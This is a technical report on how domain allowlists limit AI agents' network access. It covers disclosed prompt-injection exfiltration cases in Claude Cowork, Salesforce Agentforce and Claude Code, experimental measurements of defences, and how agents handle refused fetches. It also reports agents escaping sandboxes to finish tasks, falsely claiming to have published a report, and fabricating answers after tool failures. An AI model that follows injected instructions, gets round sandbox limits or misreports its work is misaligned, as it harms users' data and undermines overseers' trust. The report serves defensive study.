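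GitHub (April 2026) warns that turning off Copilot's recommended allowlist is likely to increase the risk of unauthorised access to outside resources. This seems backwards, because without the list the agent can reach fewer hosts, and the ones it loses include package registries where anyone can publish.

Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (May 2026) describes each allowlist entry as a "capability grant", which gives the agent every function it can reach through that domain. The company previously treated its allowlist as a filter on destinations. The difference is small for a site that only serves pages, but a cloud service may also store files, send messages or fetch other addresses for anyone with an account.

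A host can also become unsafe without its owner's knowledge. Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026), in *Silent Egress*, mention hacked websites, subdomains that an outsider has taken over, and open redirects, which are links on a trusted site that forward a visitor to any address. Checking every redirect, as described earlier, deals with open redirects, but no hostname check can detect that someone has hacked a listed site.

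### Three disclosed cases

Anthropic changed its view after an incident involving Claude Cowork, its desktop agent for office work. Cowork runs commands in a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system, and can read a folder that the user selects. Its allowlist has to include `api.anthropic.com`, because the product can't work without Anthropic's servers. Those servers also have a Files API that lets any customer upload files. A malicious document in the user's folder could contain hidden instructions and the attacker's access key, and Claude would then upload the user's other files to the attacker's account. The proxy allowed the upload because the destination was on the list. Anthropic wrote that the sandbox had "worked perfectly" even though the data was exfiltrated.

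Anthropic took months to fix this. Embrace The Red's *Claude Pirate* described the same route out of Claude's sandbox in October 2025. Anthropic first closed the report, then confirmed on 30 October that such flaws were in scope and that it should have kept the report open. PromptArmor documented the flaw in Cowork two days after the product's January 2026 launch, according to The Decoder's *Claude Cowork hit with file-stealing prompt injection days after Anthropic's launch*. Willison (2026) called the use of Anthropic's own domain a creative workaround. Security Boulevard's *Vulnerability in Anthropic’s Claude Code Shows Up in Cowork* (2026) quotes PromptArmor's complaint that Anthropic had acknowledged the earlier flaw without fixing it, and had told users to avoid giving the agent access to sensitive files. TechNadu's *Anthropic Claude Vulnerability Exposes Cowork AI to Data Exfiltration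 via Prompt Injection* reported that Anthropic was updating the virtual machine.

By May, Anthropic had added a proxy inside the virtual machine that decrypts traffic to its API. The proxy passes only requests that carry the session token Anthropic issued to that machine, so it rejects an attacker's key. It also blocks headers that would make Anthropic's servers fetch something on the agent's behalf. The proxy runs in the virtual machine because Anthropic's servers can't distinguish a Cowork request from any other customer's. Anthropic and InfoQ's *Anthropic Details How It Contains Claude Across Web, Code, and Cowork* (2026) both conclude that an allowlisted domain is more than a trusted destination. A stricter hostname rule would not have helped, since the user's requests and the attacker's went to the same host.

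In the second case, an allowed domain no longer had an owner. The security firm Noma found the flaw, known as ForcedLeak, in Agentforce, Salesforce's platform for AI agents. Companies that use Salesforce can put a form on their website where strangers leave their contact details. An attacker could hide instructions in such a form, and an agent would follow them when an employee later asked it to process the entries (Dataconomy, 2025). In Noma's demonstration, the agent sent out a list of sales leads with their email addresses. According to ThaiCERT's *ForcedLeak Vulnerability in Salesforce Agentforce Risks CRM Data Exposure via Prompt Injection*, the data could be sent out as part of an image's address.

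Salesforce had an allowlist against this, a Content Security Policy, which limits the hosts from which a browser may load a page's images and other content. But one of the allowed domains, `my-salesforce-cms.com`, had expired, so anyone could buy it. An expired domain keeps its trusted status after an attacker takes control of it, as Noma explained in Salesforce Ben. Infosecurity Magazine's *Critical Vulnerability in Salesforce AgentForce Exposed* gives the flaw's severity score as 9.4 out of 10.

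Noma reported the problem on 28 July 2025. Salesforce acknowledged it three days later and introduced a fix on 8 September. It regained control of the expired domain and, according to The Hacker News (2025), stopped its agents from sending output to untrusted addresses. The fix, Trusted URLs, is itself an allowlist, so it depends on Salesforce and its customers keeping the entries current. TechNadu's *Salesforce to Enforce Trusted URLs for Agentforce and Einstein AI* notes that an entry applies to a customer's whole Salesforce organisation and may contain wildcards. An administrator who adds a domain for one agent therefore opens it for everything else in the organisation too. Renewing every listed domain the company owns and deleting entries for services it no longer uses would prevent most failures of this kind.

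In the third case, the vendor had approved the site in advance, so users could not have found the entry by reviewing the domains in their own settings. Claude Code's fetch tool came with several sites already approved, including `huggingface.co`, where people share AI models. According to Vulners' *CVE-2026-54316 Claude Code*, the approval covered every path on the site, including repositories that an attacker controls, so the tool could open them without asking the user. The advisory classifies this as a data exfiltration flaw. It affected versions from 0.2.54 until 2.1.163. Red Hat (2026) recorded the flaw in June and rated it as medium severity. Vendors can generally prevent this by approving only the parts of a shared site that they trust, or by asking the user each time.

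### Routes outside the filter

Some traffic often bypasses the filter because of how vendors have built their products. Some tools open connections that the filter doesn't cover, and a proxy that doesn't decrypt traffic has to rely on the hostname the client supplies.

The filter itself can have bugs. ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Patches Claude Code Vulnerability That Could Bypass Sandbox Restrictions* describes a flaw that, combined with prompt injection, could have exposed passwords and access tokens. Anthropic said it had found and fixed the flaw before researchers reported it, and the fix reached users in version 2.1.88 on 31 March 2026. But Anthropic reportedly didn't assign the flaw a number in the public vulnerability database or mention it in the release notes, so a company that updates only for announced security flaws could have kept the old version. Anthropic says that in its own products,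 standard components such as virtual machines have held up, but the allowlist proxy it wrote itself failed. GitHub says sophisticated attacks may bypass Copilot's firewall, which it describes as protection for common scenarios.

Capable agents got past network limits in 2026 even without an attacker, and Anthropic has seen Claude models escape a sandbox to complete a task.

Data can also leak later, when code the agent wrote runs outside the sandbox. Anthropic warns that this may happen if the agent can change shell configuration files or folders that contain programs, and another user or process then opens those files. Claude Code prevents most of this by default because it allows writes only in the working directory, but a developer may still run the project's code on an ordinary machine afterwards. Reviewing the agent's changes first can reduce that risk, but it takes time and care.

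The consequences of a gap in the allowlist depend on what the agent can read. In the June version of Claude Code, sandboxed commands could by default read almost the whole computer, including files with cloud passwords, and they inherited any credentials in the program's environment. Administrators can block both kinds of access, and secrets kept out of the sandbox can't leak from it even if the allowlist fails completely.

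### What experiments have measured

Few researchers have measured how much protection a network restriction gives. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a survey, lists only one paper under network egress control. That paper tests a pair of filters on messages between agents, so it has little bearing on domain allowlists, and two other studies are more useful.

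Lan and colleagues at eBay asked an agent to summarise a web page with hidden instructions to send a secret to an outside server. The agent used Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. The researchers placed the instructions in different parts of the page, and the agent contacted the attacker's server in 423 of 480 runs (88.1%). It never did so in 120 runs with harmless pages. The researchers then ran one version of the attack 30 times with each of several defences.

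| Defence | Runs in which the agent tried | Runs in which a request reached the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| Tags that mark web content as untrusted | 100% | 100% |
| A prompt that forbids following web content | 66.7% | 66.7% |
| Both the tags and the prompt | 56.7% | 56.7% |
| Domain allowlist | 100% | 0% |

The allowlist had four entries and matched hostnames exactly. The zero result was almost guaranteed, because the researchers deliberately chose an attacker's domain that was not on the list. It does show that the filter worked and, unlike the prompts, didn't depend on the model's cooperation. The experiment can't show how often a real attacker would find a usable host among the allowed ones, a risk Lan and colleagues warn about. The researchers also made the attack easy by putting the secret in the model's context and giving the model very few other instructions.

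Their other filters also let nothing through, but those results are harder to interpret. One filter blocks addresses that contain words such as "collect", which appears in the researchers' sample attack addresses, but an attacker could easily choose another word. Another filter blocks random-looking strings, and the agent apparently never tried to send anything when it was in place. Lan and colleagues suggest that the model avoids such strings when it is monitored, but they don't explain how it would know about the filter.

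Singh and Srinivasa (2026), in *Where Agent Defenses Fail*, test the harder case, in which the attacker can use an approved destination. Their agent runs on a local open model and does small jobs in a code repository, some of which require it to upload a report to an approved service. In the attack runs, a file or tool result contains hidden instructions, which sometimes tell the agent to send a secret to that same service. They judge each run by what arrived at their test servers rather than by what the defences logged.

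The experiment compared five set-ups, first in a pilot of 110 runs and then in 300 runs on a larger set of tasks. The destination rule approves or refuses a request according to where it goes, much like an allowlist. In the set-ups with a relay, the sandbox has no network access, but a program outside it delivers the requests that the rule approves.

| Set-up | Secret delivered, pilot (14 attack runs) | Secret delivered, larger set (36 attack runs) | Harmless tasks completed, pilot | Harmless tasks completed, larger set |
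|---|---|---|---|---|
| No restriction | 5 | 6 | 8 of 8 | 24 of 24 |
| Destination rule | 2 | 4 | 8 of 8 | 24 of 24 |
| Sandbox with no network | 0 | 0 | 6 of 8 | 12 of 24 |
| Sandbox and relay | 2 | 4 | 8 of 8 | 24 of 24 |
| Sandbox and relay that also checks for known secrets | 0 | 2 | 8 of 8 | 24 of 24 |

Without restrictions, the agent delivered the secret 11 times, five times to the unapproved server and six times to the approved service. With the destination rule, it delivered the secret six times, so in these tasks the rule seems to have stopped every leak to an unlisted destination but none to a listed one. Singh and Srinivasa point out that authorizing a destination does not authorize the data sent there. Cutting off the network stopped all the leaks, but it also stopped every harmless upload.

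Checking the content of requests helped only partly. The relay looked for complete lines from files with secrets, so it missed a secret that the agent sent without its label. It also missed encoded secrets in a separate test. In another small experiment, the relay accepted only a fixed public message. That blocked both attacks, but also both harmless uploads, because of how the agent had written a line break. A version that tolerated different line breaks blocked the attacks and let the harmless uploads through. There were only two runs of each, and a fixed message is far easier to check than the changing addresses that a research agent requests.

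The pattern recurred in 80 runs with a commercial-style scanner, SafeAgents, and NVIDIA's OpenShell sandbox. OpenShell without network access had no harmful outcomes in 12 attack runs but completed only two of four harmless tasks. With the scanner and a relay added, it completed all four, but two of the seven attack runs that the researchers could score were harmful. Singh and Srinivasa used a single model and repeated a small number of their own tasks, so the percentages shouldn't be assumed to hold for other agents. The direction of the result is more likely to hold, because it follows from how the rules work.

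Frontier models resist injected instructions better than the small model in *Silent Egress*. In May 2026, Anthropic reported results for Claude Opus 4.7 on a benchmark by Gray Swan, a security company. Attacks succeeded about 0.1% of the time on a single attempt and 5–6% of the time after 100 attempts that adapted to the model's responses. An allowlist therefore probably prevents fewer thefts per attack with such a model, but it still matters against an attacker who can keep trying.

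An allowlist also matters when the harmful instructions come from the user. In an internal exercise at Anthropic in February 2026, a researcher persuaded an employee to paste a prompt into Claude Code that included, among routine steps, an instruction to send cloud credentials to an outside address. Claude sent them in 24 of 25 runs. Anthropic argues that only limits on network or file access would have stopped this, because the model has no reason to suspect a request from the user. An allowlist would plausibly have blocked an unlisted address, but Anthropic doesn't report running the same prompt behind one.

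### Harm that needs no way out

The three premises concern data theft. Even if they are all true, a hijacked or misinformed agent can do other kinds of damage.

An allowed page can contain injected instructions. Anthropic gives the example of a GitHub connector that passes every malware check and then loads a poisoned README into the model's context. The instructions might tell the agent to recommend a particular product, omit a warning from a summary or misuse another tool the user has connected. The agent can do all of this without contacting an unlisted host. Anthropic recommends scanning what tools return before the model reads it, and limiting what each tool can do. For example, an agent that can only read a database can't follow an instruction to delete records.

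An allowlist doesn't stop an agent from installing a harmful package from an allowed registry, and the ready-made lists for coding agents consist largely of package registries. The package's code runs inside the sandbox with the same access as the agent's commands. Companies can reduce the risk by pinning package versions, verifying signatures and reviewing the code. Anthropic notes that these checks address malicious code but miss text meant to mislead a model.

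A page on an allowed site can also be wrong without any attack. For example, a research agent may repeat an outdated figure from a government site. A short allowlist may make such errors harder to catch if it excludes the sites that would contradict them.

Finally, an agent can do damage inside the sandbox. A compromised Cowork agent could alter or delete files in the folder the user selected, so Anthropic lets users share a folder as read-only, or allow changes but not deletions. Some of Singh and Srinivasa's attacks changed protected files without sending anything out. The damage can also outlast the session. If an injected instruction gets into the agent's saved memory or project notes, the agent loads it the next time it starts.

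### What a short list still achieves

Despite these failures, an allowlist still limits where an attacker can receive data. He has to find a usable host on the list instead of using any server on the internet, and a shorter list gives him fewer chances. Suppose each listed domain has a 1% chance of letting an attacker read data sent to it, independently of the others. The chance that none of $n$ domains does is $0.99^n$, which is about 95% for five domains and 49% for 71, the length of the Codex preset. The 1% is only an illustration, and the real preset is less safe than this estimate because it includes `github.com`.

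An allowlist is especially effective against untargeted attacks. Someone who plants instructions on a web page for any agent that happens to read it doesn't know which hosts each agent can contact. The simplest place to send stolen data is the attacker's own server, which a short list blocks. The attack on Cowork, by contrast, relied on knowing that the product allows Anthropic's API. A popular preset protects less against untargeted attacks, since an attacker can guess that many coding agents can reach GitHub. Using an allowed service may also require an account or access key, which lets the service identify the attacker and shut him out.

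The filter also logs requests, and in the March 2026 version of Docker's sandboxes the log included allowed hosts as well as blocked ones. A blocked request to an unfamiliar host may be the first sign of a prompt injection, although a research agent may just have tried to reach a useful site that nobody has listed. Data theft through an allowed host is much harder to find because, as Anthropic points out, the log shows only a successful, authorised request.

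Even so, such a log is more reliable than the agent's own account. In *Silent Egress*, 95% of the successful attacks left no trace in the answer the user saw. The agent can also claim to have done something it didn't do. In Singh and Srinivasa's experiment with the fixed message, it claimed after all four refusals that it had published the report.

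## How search-then-fetch fails under an allowlist

When an allowlist blocks a fetch after a successful search, the agent has to decide how to answer without reading a page it knows exists.

### One session from question to answer

The session below is hypothetical, but its outcomes follow the rules Anthropic documented for Claude Desktop's Cowork mode on 2 December 2026. An employee at a 40-person firm asks Claude whether the firm must report a security incident to its regulator within 72 hours. The firm's allowlist contains `*.regulator.example`, `legislation.example` and `doi.org`.

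Claude runs a search and gets ten results on eight domains. Four results are on the three listed domains, and the other six are on unlisted domains. Claude tries to open the five results that look best.

| Page | Outcome | What Claude has afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| The regulator's current guidance, `regulator.example/incidents` | The app refuses, because the wildcard covers subdomains but not the apex. | A snippet: "Firms must report an incident within 72 hours." |
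| An earlier draft of the guidance, `consult.regulator.example/draft` | The page opens. | The full text, which would exempt firms with fewer than 50 staff |
| The Act behind the guidance, `legislation.example/act` | The page opens. | The full text, which lets the regulator set the deadline and exempt small firms |
| A law journal article with a `doi.org` address | `doi.org` redirects to `journal.example`, and the app refuses to follow. | The title and a snippet about penalties |
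| A law firm's summary, `lawfirm.example/72-hours` | The app refuses, because the domain isn't listed. | A snippet that mentions "a narrower exemption than expected" |

Suppose the current guidance exempts only firms with fewer than 25 staff, so this firm has to report. Claude hasn't seen that threshold. If it treats the draft as the rule, it will tell the employee that the firm is exempt and cite the regulator's website. A more careful agent would notice that the Act lets the regulator set the exemption, that the draft may have changed, and that the law firm's snippet suggests it did.

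Four of the five pages had addresses on domains the administrator meant to allow, but only two of them opened. An administrator who checks results against the list by eye would therefore overestimate what the agent can read.

### Why a page that search found won't open

The law firm's page is the simplest case, because searches aren't subject to the egress allowlist. According to Anthropic (22 October 2026), Claude Code's search tool returns only titles and addresses, so after a refusal the agent may know nothing about the page except its title. Claude can restrict a search to certain domains, so if it knew the allowlist, it could search only for pages it can open. But then it would never learn that the other pages exist.

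A refusal is harder to explain when the site appears to be on the list. On the Claude API, the cause may be an entry with a path, which works for searches but never matches a fetch. Removing the path fixes this but allows the whole site. The wildcard in the constructed session is similarly confusing because one page of the regulator's site opens and another doesn't. Comparing the two pages' hostnames usually explains the difference.

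Redirects cause refusals that an agent can't predict from the address in the search results. A DOI is a permanent identifier for a publication, and its link forwards readers to wherever the publisher keeps the text. Downloads often work this way too. In its August 2026 documentation, *CLI network requirements*, the code review company CodeRabbit warns that GitHub can redirect release downloads to other domains and advises against relying on one fixed hostname.

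Products differ in what the agent learns from a redirect. The message that a Cowork user quoted on the Mac Power Users forum names no host, so an agent that gets it after a redirect could easily conclude that `doi.org` is missing from the allowlist. When a redirect leads to a different host, Claude Code stops and gives Claude both addresses as text. Claude can then request the new address in a second call, which must pass the permission rules for that host. Claude Code follows redirects within the same host automatically, according to *Inside Claude Code's Web Tools* (2025), an independent account of the tool.

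Before a fetch, Claude Code also queries `api.anthropic.com` to check whether the domain is on Anthropic's own blocklist, which is separate from the customer's allowlist. It refuses the fetch if the lookup can't complete. A company that runs Claude through another provider may have blocked `api.anthropic.com` on purpose, in which case every fetch in its Code sessions would fail, even for allowlisted domains. Cowork doesn't perform the lookup, so a page could open in Cowork and fail in a Code session on the same laptop. The company can skip the lookup with `skipWebFetchPreflight`, which requires Claude Desktop 1.37937.0 or later, according to Anthropic.

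The blocklist is not public. *Inside Claude Code's Web Tools* shows that Claude Code sends the hostname and gets back a yes or no. The article includes a guess that Anthropic may also consider copyright and `robots.txt`, the file that lists what automated visitors may open on a site, but it describes the exact rules as opaque.

The fetch tool may be missing altogether for some accounts. If a user signs in with a Team or Enterprise account, Claude Code requests the organisation's policy from the same host at the start of a session, and withholds the tool until it can confirm that the organisation allows it. Until then, Claude cannot attempt a fetch, so no fetch fails. The `/status` command shows whether the policy loaded.

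An agent may also be able to read a page but not download it. Claude Code's fetch tool usually doesn't give Claude the page itself. A separate model call reads the page and extracts what Claude's prompt asked for, so the result may leave out details the prompt didn't ask about, such as an exemption. Anthropic suggests using a more specific prompt or downloading the page with `curl`. But according to Anthropic, sandboxed commands don't inherit the fetch tool's preapproved sites, so `curl` needs its own permission for the domain when it runs in the sandbox.

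Claude Code's cloud sessions similarly allow some GitHub requests and block others. According to Anthropic (22 November 2026), Claude can read individual files from public repositories if the session includes the default allowlist. If it requests an archive of a whole repository that isn't attached to the session, it gets a 403 error, even if the repository is public. A separate GitHub proxy controls archive requests, so adding GitHub's domains to the allowlist doesn't help.

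The app, the agent and the sandboxed shell in Claude Desktop each open their own connections, and Anthropic (September 2026) says they don't all find a company's proxy the same way. The app's connection test could therefore succeed while the agent's fetch fails.

Finally, the agent may still be working under an old list, as probably happened to the Cowork user on the Mac Power Users forum. In May 2026, edits to the list for Anthropic's cloud sessions took effect from the next run, but by November they reached existing sessions within about a minute.

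### What each error means

The table covers the refusals an agent or its user is most likely to see.

| Symptom | Where it appears | Likely cause | What to check first |
|---|---|---|---|
| `url_not_allowed` | The Claude API's fetch tool | A domain filter or a restriction on the model | Whether the entry has a path |
| "Access to this website is blocked by your network egress settings." | Claude Desktop | The host, or the target of a redirect, isn't on the allowlist. | The apex domain and any redirect, then a new task |
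| 403 in reply to CONNECT | A program in a sandbox with a proxy | The proxy refused before it contacted the site. | The exact hostname the program requested |
| 403 with `x-deny-reason: host_not_allowed` | A Claude Code cloud session | The environment's network policy | The environment's allowed domains |
| 403 that begins "GitHub access to" | A Claude Code cloud session | The repository isn't attached to the session. | The session's repositories |
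| `ENETUNREACH` | A program in a sandbox, for example in Codex | The program has no route to the site, often because it ignores the proxy. | The proxy environment variable |
| A text result with two addresses | Claude Code's fetch tool | A redirect to a different host | The permission rules for the new host |
| Every fetch fails | A Claude Code session | The blocklist lookup can't complete. | Access to `api.anthropic.com` |
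| A warning in a pull request | GitHub's Copilot | The firewall blocked a command. | The address and command in the warning |

A 403 is the most ambiguous of these, because websites also send it to visitors they want to block. A 403 in reply to CONNECT comes from the proxy, not the site, and adding the domain to the allowlist can fix it. CodeRabbit distinguishes this from a 401 or 403 that its service returns after the connection succeeds, which points to a login or account problem that changing the allowlist won't fix.

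In Anthropic's cloud sessions, the proxy may return its own response instead of refusing the connection. Anthropic's *Error reference* (May 2026) lists two signs of this: the `x-deny-reason` header and a TLS certificate that isn't the site's. It advises the user to switch the environment from Trusted to Custom and add the domain. By 22 November, Anthropic had renamed these levels, so the same list now appears under Limited, with a checkbox for package managers.

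Software can also miss a refusal. According to Anthropic (June 2026), when the Claude API's fetch tool fails, the API still returns the status code 200, which means success, and puts the error inside the response. A developer who monitors only status codes would count every refused page as a successful request. Similarly, `curl` treats a 403 from a site, or from a proxy answering in its place, as an ordinary reply unless the command includes an option to fail on errors. It could save the refusal as `report.pdf` and finish without an error.

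Copilot's warning reaches a person more reliably, but only after the work is done. A developer quoted it in *GitHub Copilot Coding AgentのFirewall設定* (2025), a post on the Japanese programming site Qiita: "I tried to connect to the following addresses, but was blocked by firewall rules". The developer complained that it was very hard to find where to enter an exception. At the time, exceptions went in a variable called `COPILOT_AGENT_FIREWALL_ALLOW_LIST_ADDITIONS`, which GitHub has since replaced with a settings page.

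### Failures that look like a blocked domain

Many pages fail to open for reasons that adding them to the allowlist would not fix. On the Claude API, the code `url_not_accessible` means the tool tried to fetch the page and got an HTTP error. The page may have moved or need a login, or the site may block automated requests. Sites can easily recognise Claude, because Claude Desktop puts its name and version in every request and Claude Code's requests begin with the label `Claude-User`. The same page may open normally in a person's browser, which can lead them to wrongly blame the company's network settings.

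Failures on pages that need JavaScript are harder to notice, because the Claude API's fetch tool may retrieve an almost empty page and report no error. An agent that misses this could conclude that the page has nothing on the subject. The tool accepts only text and PDF, and it returns an `unsupported_content_type` error for other file types. An allowed domain, such as a national statistics office's site, could therefore be of little use to an agent if its figures are published as spreadsheets.

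The seen-URL rule produces refusals that look even more like domain filtering. Anthropic's tool fetches only addresses that have already appeared in the conversation, for example in a user's message or an earlier result. Suppose Claude has read `legislation.example/act` and guesses that the second schedule is at `legislation.example/act/schedule-2`. The tool refuses that address if it hasn't appeared in the conversation, even though the domain is on the allowlist. An address that Claude finds by running code on Anthropic's servers doesn't count as seen. Anthropic's list of errors has no separate code for this rule. The description of `url_not_allowed` mentions "model restrictions" as well as domain filters, so a developer who gets that code for a listed domain should check whether the address had already appeared in the conversation.

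The tool also refuses some fetches because of limits. Its 250-character limit on addresses can exclude links from the search pages of libraries and court databases. Fetches also fail once the agent has used up the developer's maximum number, or when it sends requests too quickly. Of these failures, only the one caused by sending requests too quickly is likely to go away if the agent waits and tries again.

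Claude Code rejects any hostname without a dot, such as the bare name of a server on a company's internal network. Claude then gets an error message with an instruction to use `curl` for local servers instead.

Requesting the site's home page by the same route can quickly distinguish these failures from an allowlist problem. If the home page opens but the article doesn't, the hostname is probably allowed and the problem is with the article page. The test is less useful if the two pages have different hostnames or the allowlist contains path rules.

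### Blocks that users couldn't explain

Users often can't tell which machine refused a request, and neither can the AI assistants they ask. In May 2026, bethanyrussell told the hosting company Railway that it was blocking her service (*Production service returning 403 "host_not_allowed" from outside my home network*). An AI assistant had helped her investigate and attributed the fault to Railway. Requests from her home worked, but requests from "a sandbox VM" got a 403 with the header `x-deny-reason: host_not_allowed` and the text "Host not in allowlist".

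Those are the signs of Anthropic's cloud proxy. Her own evidence supported this, since the refusals lacked the headers that Railway adds to every successful reply, and their wording appeared nowhere in her code. The assistant had probably tested the service from inside a sandbox and mistaken the sandbox's refusal for the service's. A Railway employee could reach the service and saw nothing wrong in the logs. But bethanyrussell also couldn't reach the service from her phone, which the sandbox doesn't explain. She marked the thread as solved, though it ended without a diagnosis.

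In *Codex with 'unrestricted internet access' are still hard-blocked by an internal allowlist*, a post on OpenAI's forum stored in November 2025, another user reports that even with full access switched on, only common package sites worked and every other domain returned a 403. The user concluded that OpenAI had a hidden list that "hasn't been updated for years". The "for years" part can't be right, because Codex had offered internet access for less than six months. The user also describes setting an environment variable for full access, but Codex's cloud version controls access through the environment's settings, so the user may never have changed the access level. A fault on OpenAI's side is also possible, and the stored copy shows no reply from OpenAI.

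In the thread on `ENETUNREACH` errors, *Codex internet access not working*, one user gave a more thorough report after another had suggested the proxy variable. The reporting user's environment allowed the preset, `api.openai.com` and all HTTP methods. The setup phase could install packages, but in the agent phase every connection to `api.openai.com` failed. The name lookup succeeded, which rules out a mistyped domain. Sending requests through the proxy explicitly also failed. The user asked whether Codex honoured additional domains at all, and nobody in the thread answered.

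Sometimes the user knows why a fetch failed but still has no good way around it. In *Please add WebFetchSafe tool*, a user of the coding tool Cursor explains that people give their cloud agent the address of an article and ask it to make an app work like the one in the article. The agent can't read the article unless its domain is on the allowlist.

### What agents do after a refusal

An agent's easiest option is to answer from the search results, and research agents already do this when nothing blocks them. *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (2026) counted how many of its cited links each system had opened. Of the two systems that used OpenAI's search tool, Luna opened 9–19% and Sol opened 16–30%, depending on the dataset. In 45 of 65 reports on one dataset, Luna opened none of the pages it cited. Claude Sonnet 5 opened 1.1–3.5% of its cited links, and Claude Opus 5.5 opened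 0.2–2.3%.

The figures for Claude may exaggerate the problem, because the researchers couldn't see how much of each page the model received in Anthropic's encrypted search results. Even so, administrators can't conclude from a log without refused fetches that the allowlist was wide enough, because the agent may never have tried to open the pages it needed.

An agent that does try may turn to a weaker source on an allowed domain, like the draft guidance in the constructed session. This is hard for a reader to detect because the cited page exists, belongs to the right organisation and supports the sentence. The reader doesn't know that the agent found a better page and couldn't open it.

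Some agents retry failed fetches. Retrying can help after a timeout but not after a domain refusal, since the allowlist will be the same a second later. The agent can't always tell which failure occurred. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (2026) reports that a plugin for Google's agent framework retries a failed tool up to three times and adds guidance on how to reflect on the failure. Other frameworks let developers write their own handlers. The paper's survey of documentation and source code in October 2026 found no inference engine or gateway (the software that runs a model or passes requests to it) that rewrites or annotates a failed tool result. Unless the developer has added a handler, the model has to work out from the tool's message whether trying again could help.

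A more inventive agent may try to fetch the same page through the shell, which may have a looser allowlist, or search for a copy on an allowed site. But searches can be limited too. Claude Code allows 200 in an interactive terminal session, then instructs Claude to continue with the information it has already gathered.

Asking the user is often the best choice when someone is there to answer. Claude Code does this in two of its permission modes, but generally not in Auto mode. Unattended work is harder to handle. If a user has set Claude Desktop to ask before every fetch and a scheduled Cowork task runs in the mode that approves actions automatically, the app declines the fetch and the run continues without it. Whoever reads the result may not realize that anything is missing.

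The worst response to a blocked fetch is to fill in the missing content from memory or make it up. How often agents do this seems to depend on how clearly the tool reports its failure. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) tested four agents in 2,100 runs with a deliberately broken tool. The agents recovered and gave the correct answer in 19–68% of runs, and stated a wrong answer as fact in 6–26%. Tools that returned partial data led to the most fabrication, up to 38% of runs. When a tool denied the request outright, agents mostly admitted that they had failed.

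*Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) had a similar result. With some prompts 10% of the agents' answers were dishonest, and with others as many as 25%. In these answers, the agent either stated a value that its tool had never returned or made up an explanation for not giving one. What mattered most was whether the tool marked its response as a failure. Agents that were told of the failure reported it honestly.

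In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, partial data led to the most fabrication. An allowlist error such as `url_not_allowed` is somewhat less risky because it is a clear denial, but a research agent whose fetch fails usually still has a search snippet, which is partial data. The paper's tasks used local files, databases and a local web server, so its percentages may not apply to web research. However, its agents accepted faulty data when they first saw it and built an answer on it, and web research agents seem likely to do the same.

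Some web failures also aren't marked as failures, such as an empty list of search results or a page whose scripts didn't run. Until version 2.1.212 of Claude Code, when a server was overloaded, Claude could receive the text of an error message as if it were the page's content. Judging by the two studies, these unmarked failures are the ones likely to lead to invented answers.

Instructions about tool failure can make agents' answers more honest. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* found that none of the nine agent-framework prompts it examined told the agent what to do when a tool fails. Adding one sentence that named a failure state cut dishonest answers by about a factor of ten, and the same sentence worked in three other frameworks. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* instead added a monitor that compared the agent's claims with the tools' output and told the agent to correct itself. Fabrication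 fell from 17.3% to 10.8% of runs, and correct recovery rose from 45.6% to 56.3%.

The benchmark *When Tools Fail* (2026) used a stricter instruction. The agent may not replace a tool result with its own knowledge, and if a required step is impossible, it must stop and report which step failed and why. The ban on silent substitution suits research well, but stopping altogether is probably too strict. In the constructed session, Claude could still give the employee the text of the Act, a likely deadline and the address of the page that settles the matter.

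### Naming the refused sources in the answer

An agent's answer should list the sources it tried and failed to open, because otherwise the reader can't tell whether a fact doesn't exist or the agent couldn't open the source that states it. A reader would act differently on "The guidance has no exemption" than on "I couldn't open the guidance," but an agent that has seen only search snippets can easily write the first when only the second is true.

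An allowlist also blocks the same sites every time, so a research department that uses one agent for a year may get answers that all lack material from the same journals and regulator. Comparing those answers with one another won't reveal the gap.

The reader can often correct the answer in a minute, since a person's browser usually isn't subject to the agent's allowlist. In the constructed session, a useful note would read, "I couldn't open the regulator's current guidance at `regulator.example/incidents`, because the network settings block it. The 50-staff exemption comes from an earlier draft and may have changed." This note gives the address, the reason and the claim that depends on the missing page. The employee can open the guidance and find the 25-staff limit, and the administrator can see that the apex domain needs to be added to the allowlist.

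The agent should mention pages it chose to open but couldn't, especially if they were primary sources or seemed likely to contradict the answer. It doesn't need to mention every unlisted page in the search results. Six of the ten results in the session were on unlisted domains, and listing them all would make the one that matters easy to miss.

The note should copy the error as the tool reported it. Agents can be wrong about causes, as the Railway case shows, and the failures counted in *Fabrication After Tool Failure* include invented reasons. The paper's added sentence also makes the agent leave a flag that a simple text search can find. A company could use these flags to collect refused sources from many answers, but it should still compare them with the tool log, because an agent won't leave a flag if it never tried to open a page or didn't notice that a fetch had failed.

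## What unlisted domains cost a research task

A blocked page may have no effect on the agent's answer because another allowed page has the same fact, or it may prevent the agent from answering at all. The damage depends on how many pages the task needs, whether they can replace one another, and how many of them the list allows.

### Coverage

Coverage is the share of the pages a task needs that are on allowed domains. It can differ from the share of search results on those domains. In the session about incident reporting, the agent could have opened some of the ten search results, but the answer depended on the regulator's current guidance, which the app refused to fetch.

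Let $c$ be the coverage, treated as the chance that the agent can reach any one needed page, and suppose that $k$ pages are relevant and that access to one doesn't depend on access to another. Then

$$P(\text{all } k \text{ reachable})=c^k \qquad\text{and}\qquad P(\text{at least one reachable})=1-(1-c)^k.$$

If the list covers 80% of pages ($c=0.8$) and a task needs five of them ($k=5$), the agent can reach all five only 33% of the time. If any one of the five is enough, the agent has an 83% chance of reaching at least one even when $c=0.3$.

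The second formula fits facts that many sites repeat, such as the date of an election. The first fits a comparison of fines in five countries, or a chain of questions in which each page supplies the search term for the next. It also fits claims that something doesn't exist, because the agent can't conclude that a rule has no exemption until it has read every page where one could appear.

Many tasks fall in between. For example, a careful researcher may want two sources for a claim. With $c=0.3$ and five candidate pages, the chance of reaching at least two is 47%.

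For a long report, the average number of missing pages, $k(1-c)$, is more informative than the chance of missing none. *DeepResearch Bench* (2025) counted about 111 effective citations per report from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro research agent. If each led to a different page, an allowlist with a coverage of 0.8 would block about 22 of those pages.

The effect of losing 22 sources depends on whether the answer needed them. *DeepTRACE* (2025) estimated the share of listed sources that each research system's answers needed, which ranged from 5.5% to 87.5%. A system at the low end could lose many sources and still support the same statements, unless the allowlist blocked the few that were needed.

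### Pages that share a domain

The two formulas fail when several needed pages are on the same domain, because a domain rule usually allows or blocks them together. If all five are on one statistics office's site, the agent gets either all of them or none. The exponent should then be the number of separate domains, not the number of pages.

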